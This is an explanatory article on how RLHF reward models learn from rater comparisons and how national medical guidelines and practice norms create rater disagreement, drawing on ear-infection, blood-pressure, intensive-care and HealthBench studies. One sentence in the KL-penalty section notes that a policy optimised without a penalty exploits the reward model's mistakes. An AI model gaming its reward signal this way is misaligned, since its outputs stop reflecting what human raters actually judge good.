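# How differences between raters' countries and professional standards shape what a reward model learns

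## What is a reward model, and how do raters shape it?

A reward model reads a question and a candidate answer and returns a numerical score for how good the answer is. AI developers build reward models from human judgements. They show people two or more answers to the same question, record which one each person prefers, and adjust the model until preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. They then train the AI that will talk to users to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the people who compare or grade the answers are called raters.

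Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this recipe to make InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and on tasks whose results a program can check (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). It is still in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions hired workers who help improve the models through "preference selection", and *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, includes an RLHF stage. The Rufus-Air team collected no new human labels for that stage. They used an existing open reward model, so whatever standards it had learned were passed on to the new language model.

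Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed on about 73% of comparisons. The team acknowledged that the result reflected this group and not any broader notion of "human values". For specialised subjects, developers now also turn to professionals. OpenAI (2026) wrote in January that more than 260 physicians practising in 60 countries had reviewed its models' answers, and that their feedback had "directly informed model training". In June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 answers and that their feedback went into rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for grading an answer. The example below, in which physicians choose between two answers, is therefore the textbook case rather than a description of OpenAI's own pipeline.

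### From a rater's choice to a score

A parent asks an AI whether their son needs antibiotics for a middle-ear infection that a doctor has diagnosed. The AI produces two answers. Answer A advises giving pain relief, watching the boy for two or three days, and returning to the doctor if he is no better. Doctors call this watchful waiting, and *Antibiotic treatment of acute and recurrent otitis media in children*, an Italian consensus statement, puts the observation period at 48 to 72 hours. Answer B advises starting amoxicillin, a common antibiotic, today.

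Both answers are defensible. Over 80% of these infections clear up without antibiotics, according to *Watchful Waiting for Children With Acute Otitis Media*. The drugs can cause vomiting, diarrhoea and rash, and unnecessary use breeds resistant bacteria. But *Clinical practice guidelines for acute otitis media in children* (Suzuki, Dewez and colleagues, 2020) explains that doctors prescribe them to control symptoms and to prevent rare but serious complications such as meningitis.

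When a physician reads two answers to a prompt and picks one, the developer's dataset gains a row containing the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y^+$ and the rejected answer $y^-$. The row does not record who the physician was, where she practises or why she preferred that answer.

To turn rows like this into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts the gap between two scores into a probability:

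$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers A to B on prompt $x$. The score of answer A is $r(x,A)$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 in A's favour gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the gap. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a score of 3.2 has no meaning on its own.

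Training then means searching for the score function that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice developers minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the data:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-) \in \mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of comparisons, $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the reward model, and $r_\theta$ is the score the model gives with those numbers. A comparison adds little to the loss if the preferred answer already scores well above the rejected one, and much more if the order is wrong. With a score gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the order is right and 1.31 if it is wrong. Training on each comparison therefore raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's, most strongly where the model had them the wrong way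 round.

Now suppose a hundred physicians judge the same pair, and 70 choose A. The vote share of A, the fraction of raters who prefer it, is 0.7. If the model can give this pair any scores, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the vote share, which makes the gap $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. Vote shares are rarely this easy to see in real datasets. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had a single rater label most comparisons, and a reward model trained on such data has to estimate the split from other people's judgments on similar prompts.

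### From the score to the AI's behaviour

Researchers call the AI under training the policy and write it $\pi$, because for every prompt it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible answer $y$. The raters have gone home by this stage. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

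The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, taken over the training prompts on the outside and over the policy's own answers on the inside. So the first term is the expected reward. The second term is the KL penalty. It compares the policy with $\pi_0$, the model that training started from, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

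This quantity is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that $\pi_0$ would seldom have given. The strength $\lambda$ sets how heavily the policy is penalised for moving away from $\pi_0$. (Ouyang and colleagues write $\beta$ for $\lambda$, while some later authors write $\beta$ for $1/\lambda$.) Developers include the penalty because a reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy trained to maximise its scores without a penalty ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

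In the ear-infection case, answers that resemble A score higher, so training makes them more frequent, by an amount that depends on $\lambda$. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when the penalty is weak, even a small gap between two scores can shift a large amount of probability. If physicians split 70–30, the AI's advice may therefore not split in the same proportion.

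### One scale of quality

The Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer one score, which is the same for all raters. Lambert gives the usual interpretation, in which each item has a hidden strength and people's preferences are a noisy reflection of it. Under this interpretation, all hundred physicians perceive the same difference in quality, with the same noise. The 30 who chose B did so by chance, and any of them would choose A about seven times in ten if asked repeatedly.

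But 70 physicians who would always choose A and 30 who would always choose B produce the same hundred rows, the same loss and the same gap of 0.85 as physicians who are each unsure and split 70 to 30. The data on this pair can't distinguish the two situations, and a developer who fits the standard loss in effect assumes that the physicians are unsure. Halpern and colleagues describe this as treating raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain everybody's comparisons at once, though there may be no such person. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that even combining comparisons from many evaluators doesn't recover a neutral human preference, because the resulting score depends on how developers sampled the comparisons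 and which loss they chose.

Raters' preferences overlap a good deal. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters in the fifth group 69.6% of the time, slightly less than the 72.4% for raters whose data was used in training. However, all of these raters had passed the same screening, which partly tested how well they agreed with the researchers, so the result is weak evidence that physicians who trained under different national guidelines would agree as closely.

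Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that whether disagreement between raters can be treated as noise depends on the raters' role. Some raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, so any deviation from that judgement is an error. Others supply evidence. If the evidence concerns an objective fact, a majority vote may be a good way to reduce error, but if it concerns what a community believes, the spread of opinion is what needs to be measured. Coyne also allows for raters who have authority as representatives of the public, in which case disagreements need to be settled fairly.

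Physicians fit this scheme awkwardly because their choice between A and B mixes factual questions with judgements. More votes from competent people may help settle whether amoxicillin shortens a child's earache, which is a factual question. But competent people with the same facts can differ on whether a modest benefit is worth the side effects and the added antibiotic resistance.

### The rater's country as hidden context

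Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, introduced the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's judgement but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. Where the standard theory gives each answer $a$ a value $u(a)$, they write $u(a,z)$, with $z$ standing for the hidden part. The developer sees only the average over $z$:

$$p(A \succ B) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\mathbf{1}\{u(A,z) > u(B,z)\}\big]$$

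The bracket equals 1 when a rater with context $z$ values A more and 0 when she values B more (ties count as one half), so $p$ is A's share of the vote. In the paper's example, $z$ is income, and the raters are customers of a chatbot for American school leavers applying to college. Most of them come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. When the company trains on this feedback, the chatbot mentions the grant less often, and the students who needed to hear about it lose out.

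A rater's country can have the same effect. In 2017 and 2018, Suzuki and colleagues found national guidelines on children's ear infections for 17 European countries. Fifteen recommended watchful waiting, with exceptions for certain groups such as children with severe symptoms. The Finnish and Czech guidelines allowed doctors to consider immediate antibiotics for any case, as did the American one, and the World Health Organization's guideline of the time recommended antibiotics for every child with a confirmed infection. Two conscientious physicians can therefore choose different answers because each follows the guidance they know. The reward model receives only their choices, without the countries that help to explain them.

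A practice norm is what professionals in a given country or school of practice regard as the right way to handle a case. A guideline is good evidence of the norm but can differ from it. *Watchful Waiting for Children With Acute Otitis Media* reports that doctors used watchful waiting in only 15.6% of 140,579 visits. A rater may well judge by what her colleagues do, whatever the guideline recommends.

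Two physicians might disagree over A and B for reasons other than different norms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that people make these judgements under instructions, cultural context, time pressure and ambiguity. Time pressure causes mistakes. For example, a physician near the end of a long session might overlook the return visit in answer A and choose B, even though she would choose A if she saw the pair again the next morning.

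Raters read an ambiguous question in different ways. The parent never gave the boy's age, so one Danish physician pictures an 18-month-old with both ears infected and prefers antibiotics, while another pictures a three-year-old with one sore ear and prefers to wait. Both are following the Danish guideline. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this risk in their own project, where raters had to infer what users wanted from prompts the raters hadn't written.

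A difference in norms remains after slips and misreadings are removed. Even if the prompt includes every detail (three years old, one ear, mild pain, no discharge) and both physicians have time to reread it, the Danish physician still waits and a colleague who follows that WHO guideline still prescribes. More ratings will average out slips, and fuller prompts will remove many misreadings, but neither resolves this disagreement. The dataset records a slip, a misreading and a foreign norm in the same way, as a row with B ranked first.

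### What pooling might produce

Pooling means training one reward model on all raters' judgements without identifying which rater made each one. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in an idealised setting, the pooled scores rank answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, but this result doesn't establish what happens to any particular norm.

Amoxicillin dosing illustrates the possibilities. Among the European guidelines, seven set a high daily dose (75 to 90 milligrams per kilogram of body weight) and five a low one (30 to 60). A reward model trained on pooled ratings might give its highest score to a compromise of about 67 milligrams per kilogram, which is in neither range. It might instead learn the majority's norm and favor the high dose everywhere, including in countries whose doctors use the low one. Or it might score the two doses nearly equally, in which case the KL penalty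 would keep the policy near whatever the starting model already tended to recommend.

The reward model might instead learn different norms for different prompts. Prompts contain clues to where they come from, such as the language, a brand name or the way a parent describes the local clinic. If Danish physicians mostly judge prompts in Danish, the model could learn the Danish norm for those prompts without a country label. A parent in Copenhagen who writes in English might then get advice that follows another country's norm.

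## How far do professional standards differ between countries?

Dutch doctors gave antibiotics to 31% of their patients with middle-ear infections, compared with more than 90% in most other countries, according to *National differences in incidence of acute mastoiditis* (2001). Some of that gap must reflect different practice norms, since Dutch doctors usually observed a child before prescribing. But the rate also depends on which children doctors see. If Dutch parents went to the doctor on the first evening of an earache and parents elsewhere waited three days, Dutch doctors would see more mild infections and prescribe less often, even if doctors everywhere would treat the same child the same way. Doctors may also differ in what they count as an ear infection.

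Physicians who compare AI answers all read the same prompt, so differences between their patients don't directly affect the comparison. In the studies closest to this situation, doctors from several countries watch the same patient on film or read the same case on paper. The best-known example comes from psychiatry.

### One patient, two diagnoses

In 1961 Morton Kramer, of the US National Institute of Mental Health, published admission statistics for mental hospitals in the United States and Britain. For most age groups, the American admission rate for schizophrenia was about five times the British rate. Cooper and Sartorius (2003) recall in *Remembering Robert Kendell* that people who had worked in both countries already suspected this was because American psychiatrists seemed to diagnose schizophrenia in almost anyone who was seriously ill. Cooper and Sartorius both joined the US-UK Diagnostic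 Project, which set out to test this explanation.

The project's researchers conducted semi-structured interviews with hospital patients in both countries and reviewed case records. They also filmed diagnostic interviews with eight patients, three American and five English, and showed the tapes to large audiences of psychiatrists in the eastern United States and the British Isles. The two audiences disagreed badly about some of the patients. The American concept of schizophrenia included part of what British psychiatrists called depression and much of what they called mania, neurosis or personality disorder. The researchers concluded that the fivefold gap in admissions came mostly from the hospitals' different diagnostic criteria.

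Psychiatrists responded to results like these by writing explicit diagnostic criteria, but agreement is still modest. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, recruited 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 European and South American countries. Each doctor received two of nine written cases and chose from a list of 30 diagnoses. Two doctors who read the same case agreed about 55% of the time. Some of that is luck, because two doctors picking diagnoses at random, in the proportions the whole group used, would agree 13.1% of the time. Krippendorff's $\alpha$, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

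$$\alpha = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.549 - 0.131}{1 - 0.131} \approx 0.48$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Agreement on individual cases varied widely around the average. On a case of bipolar disorder, 94% of doctors gave the same diagnosis. On a case that the researchers had written as schizophrenia, 41% chose obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% chose schizophrenia. Boberg and colleagues think many doctors focused too much on the obsessive symptoms and too little on the psychotic ones, which would mean that these doctors differed in how they interpreted the case.

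It is unclear how much of this comes from nationality. The paper finds no significant difference in agreement by doctors' position or years of experience, but it doesn't compare them by country. All 19 countries officially use the same diagnostic manual, the ICD-10, so the study may well understate how much psychiatrists trained on different manuals would disagree.

The pattern of the 1960s may be recurring with childhood bipolar disorder. Among 10- to 14-year-olds, American hospitals discharged 134 per 100,000 with this diagnosis and English hospitals 0.48, according to *‘Pediatric Bipolar Disorder’ rates are still lower than claimed*. *Controversies concerning the diagnosis and treatment of bipolar disorder in children* reports one explanation: the American manual of the time allowed the diagnosis after a single manic episode, while the ICD-10 required repeated episodes. That difference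 probably can't explain all of a nearly 300-fold gap. Unless clinicians in both countries assess the same patients, nobody can say how much of the rest comes from diagnostic habits and how much from differences in who is admitted to hospital.

### Immediate, delayed or no antibiotics

Looking up what each country's guideline recommends for the same child is an easier way to hold the patient constant. The table does this for four children with ear infections, mild symptoms and no other illness. The American column follows the 2013 guideline of the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), and the British one follows the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). The Danish and French columns come from the guidelines that Suzuki and colleagues collected. A back-up prescription is one that the parents keep and use only if the child gets worse or has not started to improve within three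 days.

| Child | United States | United Kingdom | Denmark | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years, one ear, no discharge | Antibiotics or observation | None or back-up | Wait | Wait |
| 3 years, one ear, with discharge | Antibiotics | None, back-up or immediate | Consider immediate | Wait |
| 18 months, one ear, no discharge | Antibiotics or observation | None or back-up | Wait | Consider immediate |
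| 18 months, both ears, no discharge | Antibiotics | None, back-up or immediate | Consider immediate | Consider immediate |

All four countries accept watching and waiting for the three-year-old with one sore ear and no discharge. A physician from any of them could therefore choose answer A in the earlier example, although only the American guideline also supports answer B. The guidelines differ more on the 18-month-old with two infected ears. An American doctor who follows the AAP should prescribe antibiotics, while a British doctor who follows NICE may send the family home with only painkillers and advice on when to come back.

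Suzuki and colleagues judged the European guidelines to be similar. The guidelines do share a general approach, but they differ in their triggers for immediate treatment. The French guideline lists an age under two years and the Danish one an age under six months. Discharge from the ear is a trigger in most of the countries but not in France, though the French guideline does call for a prescription if the doctor considers the parents unreliable. Raters from these countries would agree on many prompts about ear infections but disagree about immediate treatment when a child has ear discharge or falls between the countries' age cutoffs.

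One country's guidelines can also be misdescribed in another's. The Italian consensus statement *Antibiotic treatment of acute and recurrent otitis media in children* describes NICE as recommending immediate antibiotics for children under two with both ears infected, but NICE lists that as only one of three options. An Italian physician who relied on this document would think the British guidance is stricter than it is.

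National reputations can mislead too. When American and French physicians judged ear-infection cases for *do parents and physicians differ making decisions about acute otitis media*, both groups chose antibiotics in 53% of cases, and both relied most on the physical examination, especially the appearance of the eardrum. (Equal totals don't prove that they treated the same children, but the shared reliance on the eardrum suggests a good deal of overlap.)

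### A blood pressure of 134/84

The disagreement is clearer for blood pressure because the guidelines use numerical thresholds. For example, a 60-year-old woman might have repeated readings of 134/84 and no history of heart disease, and her doctor might estimate her ten-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or similar event at 12%.

Under the 2025 guideline of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, hypertension starts at 130/80, so the patient has it. Her risk is above the guideline's cut-off of 7.5%, so her doctor should prescribe a drug now, along with advice on diet and exercise. The European Society of Cardiology's 2024 guideline puts hypertension at 140/90 and classes her pressure as "elevated". Since her risk is above 10%, she should try changing her habits for three months and start a drug if her pressure is still 130/80 or higher. NICE's 2019 hypertension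 guideline also requires 140/90 in the clinic, plus an average of at least 135/85 from readings taken at home or with a portable monitor. By that standard she doesn't have hypertension, and her doctor should measure her pressure again within five years.

So if three doctors each followed a different guideline correctly, one would give her a prescription, one a three-month trial of exercise and diet, and one an appointment some years away. In practice they might differ more, because the guidelines use different risk calculators, which may not all put her risk at 12%. If her blood pressure were 165/105, confirmed at home, all three would prescribe medication.

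### When treatment stops in intensive care

*Variations in end-of-life practices in intensive care units worldwide (Ethicus-2)* (2021) followed real patients, different ones in each country, in 199 intensive care units across 36 countries during 2015 and 2016. Of 87,951 people admitted, the study included the 12,850 who died or whose doctors limited life-sustaining treatment. Doctors usually limited treatment by withholding it (not starting a ventilator, for example) or withdrawing it (stopping treatment already under way). The table gives two of the outcomes as shares of the included patients in each region.

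| Region | Patients | Doctors withdrew treatment | Died after failed resuscitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Europe | 2,305 | 52.8% | 3.7% |
| Australia and New Zealand | 541 | 45.7% | 4.3% |
| Latin America | 571 | 5.8% | 28.0% |
| Africa | 162 | 13.0% | 65.4% |

These differences are very large, and they probably reflect norms to a large extent. When a patient dies after failed resuscitation, doctors were still trying to restart the heart at the end, whereas in northern Europe they had usually decided beforehand to limit treatment. But the figures have the same weakness as the Dutch antibiotic rate. A hospital with few intensive care beds may admit different patients from a hospital with many, and the study found that age and diagnosis, as well as region, were linked to decisions to limit treatment. *Variability in forgoing life-sustaining treatment practices in critically Ill patients*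 cites earlier evidence that doctors limited treatment more often for patients with septic shock and pneumonia, so someone comparing regions could easily mistake a difference in diagnoses for a difference in culture.

Differences inside Europe are also large. In the first Ethicus study, which *End-of-Life Practices in the Intensive Care Unit* summarises, the share of included patients whose doctors withdrew treatment ranged from 5% to 69% between countries. However, that study covered 37 intensive care units in 17 countries, about two per country, so one unusual hospital could make its whole country look unusual. Ethicus-2 had more units per country but did not draw them at random. Its German sample, for instance, consisted of 11 units recruited through a network for critical care trials, according to *End-of-life practices in 11 German intensive care units*.

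### Why the standards differ

Doctors may read the same evidence differently. Much of the argument over blood pressure goes back to SPRINT, an American trial published in 2015. Patients treated to a systolic pressure (the first of the two numbers) below 120 had about a quarter fewer major cardiovascular events than patients treated to below 140, but more fainting and kidney injury. The trial used an automatic device, often with no staff in the room, which tends to give lower readings than an ordinary clinic visit. A guideline committee can therefore accept the result and still doubt that the same blood pressure numbers apply in its own country's clinics. The evidence on ear infections was weaker. *Antimicrobials for acute otitis media*, an international review, found that some trials were too small to detect a moderate benefit, which made it easier for each country to keep its existing practice.

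Differences in disease patterns are the best reason for national standards to differ. For example, a higher dose of amoxicillin makes sense where many bacteria resist it. But only 7 of the 17 European guidelines that Suzuki and colleagues examined referred to their own country's resistance data, and four explicitly based their findings on other countries' guidelines. Local resistance therefore can't be the documented reason for most of the variation in dosing.

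Resources matter most in intensive care. Martin-Loeches, Sprung and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Ethicus-2 by national income in *End-of-life decision disparities according to the gross national income* and found that end-of-life decisions differed between richer and poorer countries. Part of the difference may arise because doctors can't withdraw a treatment that their hospital never had. Drug supply also limits what doctors can do, on a smaller scale. A physician whose local pharmacies don't stock a drug will mark down an answer that recommends it, and she is right to do so for her own patients.

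Law constrains doctors directly. Ethicus-2 found a link between a country's end-of-life legislation and how often doctors limited treatment, and where the law is unclear, they may continue treatment for fear of a lawsuit. In legal work, the answer often depends on the jurisdiction. Suppose a widow asks whether she can leave her whole estate to a charity and nothing to her two adult children. An English solicitor would say that she generally can, though the children might apply to a court for reasonable provision. A French notary would say that she can't, because French law reserves two-thirds of the estate for them. The solicitor and the notary don't disagree, since each would accept the other's answer once the country is specified. The three doctors in the example of the woman with a blood pressure of 134/84 might not accept one another's answers even then.

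Those doctors differ partly over values, which can be hard to separate from evidence. The Italian consensus cites an estimate that one extra child recovers from the symptoms for every four children under two treated for infections in both ears. Two doctors can accept that figure and still disagree about whether to prescribe. Countries also differ on who should decide. The American ear-infection guideline in Suzuki and colleagues' review called for a joint decision with the parents whatever the child's age, and the Polish one only for children under two. *End-of-Life Practices in the Intensive Care Unit* lists religion and culture among the influences on doctors' decisions.

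The remaining cause is habit. Froom, Culpepper and colleagues noted in *A Cross-National Study of Acute Otitis Media* that British doctors gave antibiotics for five to seven days and American doctors for ten, though patients in the two countries probably don't need different lengths of treatment for ear infections. Hospitals have habits too, and *Derivation and performance of an end-of-life practice score* tested whether routines such as family meetings and daily discussions of the right level of care could help explain why some units limit treatment more often than others.

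### Wennberg's three categories

The American physician John Wennberg, who studied why medical care varies from place to place, classified care by what should determine how much of it people get. Effective care, one of his categories, has benefits that far outweigh its harms, so nearly every eligible patient should receive it, as with insulin for type 1 diabetes. If doctors in one country provide it to a smaller share of these patients than doctors in another, patients are missing out, and no one would defend the lower rate as a local norm.

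Preference-sensitive care involves a choice between reasonable options with different drawbacks. A woman with early breast cancer, for example, can often choose between having the whole breast removed and having only the tumour removed, followed by radiotherapy, with similar chances of survival. Wennberg argued that the patient's preferences should decide such cases, but that the doctor's preferences often decide them in practice. Treatment for mild ear infections is also preference-sensitive, and so, arguably, is treatment for the 134/84 blood pressure reading.

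Some care, such as specialist visits, hospital stays and days in intensive care, is supply-sensitive, meaning that its frequency depends on local capacity. Doctors fill more beds where more are available, usually without noticing that their standard differs from that of colleagues elsewhere.

A physician comparing two AI answers might reject one because it omits a treatment that plainly works, because she would weigh the side effects differently, or because it refers the patient to a specialist and the waiting list in her region is nine months long. A developer deciding which differences between raters to keep would want to treat these reasons differently.

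### Variation inside a country

Wennberg's best-known early finding was about differences within a single American state. In 1973 he and Alan Gittelsohn reported that the rate of tonsil removal varied more than tenfold between hospital areas in Vermont, a small and fairly uniform state, so a single statewide rate would have described hardly any of those areas.

Dutch doctors, too, seem less restrained with antibiotics than their reputation suggests. *Analysis of under and overprescribing of antibiotics in acute otitis media* (2005) examined 222 patients who had no reason to receive an antibiotic under the Dutch national guideline. Their family doctors prescribed one to 79 (36%). The odds of a prescription were about three times as high for patients who were more severely ill, and twice as high if the doctor thought the patient expected one. The doctors recognised the guideline's criteria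 as important but often gave them too much weight.

American practice varies less in the available figures, although doctors use watchful waiting far less often than the guideline permits. In *Watchful Waiting for Children With Acute Otitis Media*, family doctors used it in about 12% of visits and paediatricians in about 16%. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because only one of the three health systems could label a prescription as delayed. In the other two, a doctor who told a parent to hold off for two days often would have left no record of it.

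Even when countries share a guideline, doctors in the same hospital may not all follow it. The European Society of Hypertension published a guideline in 2023, a year before the European Society of Cardiology's, and for most patients without heart disease it recommends drugs only at 140/90 or above. Two specialists in the same Madrid hospital could each follow a European guideline and still disagree about whether the woman with a reading of 134/84 should eventually take a drug.

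## How much of the disagreement among raters comes from their country?

The best evidence on this question would be an analysis of a large set of AI answers, each graded by several physicians from each of several countries. Nobody appears to have published one. The closest is a study of HealthBench, a collection of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025 for testing AI models.

### Where the variation in HealthBench grades lies

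OpenAI recruited an international group of 262 physicians for HealthBench. In one part of the project, a physician read a conversation, an AI's reply and a single criterion, such as whether the reply tells the user to seek emergency care, and marked the criterion as met or not met. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these marks by 186 physicians. The marks cover 29,511 cases, each a combination of conversation, reply and criterion. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

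To see where the variation comes from, Borgohain and Mariathas fitted the model

$$y = \mu + a_{\text{physician}} + b_{\text{criterion}} + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met", and $\mu$ is the overall average. $a$ is how much more or less often a particular physician marks criteria as met, $b$ is how easy a particular criterion is to meet, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else. Each term's share is its variance divided by the total variance.

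| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physicians' share is level noise, meaning differences in raters' overall leniency. Borgohain and Mariathas take the term from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors. These differences are small here. A physician one standard deviation more lenient than average marks a criterion as met about 6.6 percentage points more often.

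Pattern noise is a difference in how raters react to particular cases. One physician may be strict about drug doses and relaxed about follow-up advice, while her colleague is the reverse, and their average grades could still be the same. Occasion noise occurs when the same person judges the same case differently on another day. No HealthBench physician graded a case twice, so the size of occasion noise in HealthBench is unknown, but it may be large. In an earlier study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

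Borgohain and Mariathas treat the whole 81.8% as pattern and occasion noise, which overstates the disagreement. Their model has no term for the individual case, so that share also includes differences between good and bad replies, on which physicians may agree completely. Their other figures allow a rough correction. Two physicians who graded the same case gave different marks about 22% of the time, and for yes-or-no marks the variance within a case is half the disagreement rate, or 0.11. Disagreement therefore makes up around 60% of the total variance of 0.18. Leniency accounts for about 4% of the 0.11, so it is still a minor cause.

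Country can't have much effect on average leniency. If Brazilian physicians graded more leniently than Japanese ones, the difference would be part of the 2.4%, because the model gives each physician a single leniency value that includes any effect of her country. But Borgohain and Mariathas never tested country. They worked with anonymised ID numbers and had to guess even a physician's specialty from the cases she graded.

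A practice norm would show up mainly in pattern noise, and there is little data for measuring that. Most cases (94.1%) had exactly two physician graders, so nearly every disagreement is between two individuals, and we can't tell from a single grade whether a physician was following a norm or made a mistake.

There is slight evidence that physicians do have stable grading patterns. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for how each physician treats each criterion, the criterion's 15.8% share of the variance split roughly in half. So consistent differences over particular criteria seem to account for about three times as much variance as general leniency, and some of those differences could come from physicians' countries.

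The clearest cause of disputes in the study is missing information. HealthBench's physicians had separately labelled many of the prompts by type of uncertainty. Where the prompt left out context or was ambiguous, graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases, compared with 13.2% where the label was "no uncertainty". Where only the medicine was uncertain, the figure was 13.4%, which is practically the same. (The labels explain just 3.4% of the variation in whether graders disagreed, so most disputes remain unexplained.)

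This does not rule out national norms as a source of disagreement, because countries can differ on settled medical questions as well as unsettled ones. The American and British guidelines give definite but different answers for the woman with a blood pressure of 134/84, so doctors in neither country need feel uncertain about her. A prompt can also leave out the patient's country, in which case each physician may assume it is their own.

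### Why a small average effect can hide a strong norm

A national norm can almost completely determine how physicians grade a few items while barely changing their average grade. Suppose equal numbers of physicians from two countries, North and South, grade the same items. On 95% of the items, country makes no difference, and physicians mark the criterion as met 77% of the time. The other 5% are contested, such as replies that recommend immediate antibiotics for a toddler when the two countries' guidelines differ on treatment. On these items, 90% of North's physicians mark the criterion as met, compared with 10% of South's.

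| Items | North approves | South approves | Variance that country explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (95%) | 77% | 77% | 0% |
| Contested (5%) | 90% | 10% | 64% |
| All, comparing averages only | 77.65% | 73.65% | 0.2% |

The bottom row is what a study of leniency would find. Each country's average is 2 points from the joint average of 75.65%, so the variance between the countries is $0.02^2 = 0.0004$. The total variance of yes-or-no marks with that average is $0.7565 \times 0.2435 \approx 0.184$, and country's share of it is about 0.2%. On the contested items each country is 40 points from the joint average of 50%, which gives

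$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.5 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.16}{0.25} = 64\%$$

An effect of 0.0004 could easily be part of the 0.0043 that Borgohain and Mariathas found for physicians. The main effect of country would be zero if South's physicians were the ones who approved on half of the contested items, because the two countries' averages would then be equal. Country would still explain 64% of the variance on those items. But even if an analysis allowed the effect of country to vary by item, country would explain only about 4% of all variance, because contested items are rare.

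Nobody has measured how many HealthBench cases are like this, and 5% may be too high, especially since physicians had agreed on the criteria in advance. But the guidelines on ear infections and blood pressure do differ in roughly this way. A reward model scores individual answers, so what it learns about patients for whom the guidelines differ depends on the contested items and hardly at all on the average.

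### Three American psychiatrists

Physicians from the same country can also apply different standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health problems. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote the replies. After practising with the rating scales together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists worked alone, scoring each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm.

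Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of the variance in single ratings that reflects differences between the replies. Higher values mean more agreement. The values ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors, and anything under 0.40 is usually considered poor. They may be low partly because the replies were too similar. If all four models write competent replies, there are few real differences to rate, so even raters who mostly agree can get a low coefficient.

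The psychiatrists differed systematically. Reliability was lowest for boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply stated the AI's limits. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while Psychiatrist A used 3, 4 and 5. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A scored 4.

In interviews afterwards, C said they gave high scores only to replies that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The three also described different priorities. A looked first for anything that could hurt someone, B asked whether the person would go on to seek help, and C put the most weight on the user's culture and circumstances.

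The psychiatrists disagreed about every topic, but Jafari and colleagues report that they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. On average, their scores deviated by 0.598 points for replies that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for replies about ADHD. However, the paper's own figure for replies that might reinforce hallucinations was slightly higher, at 0.602. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale.

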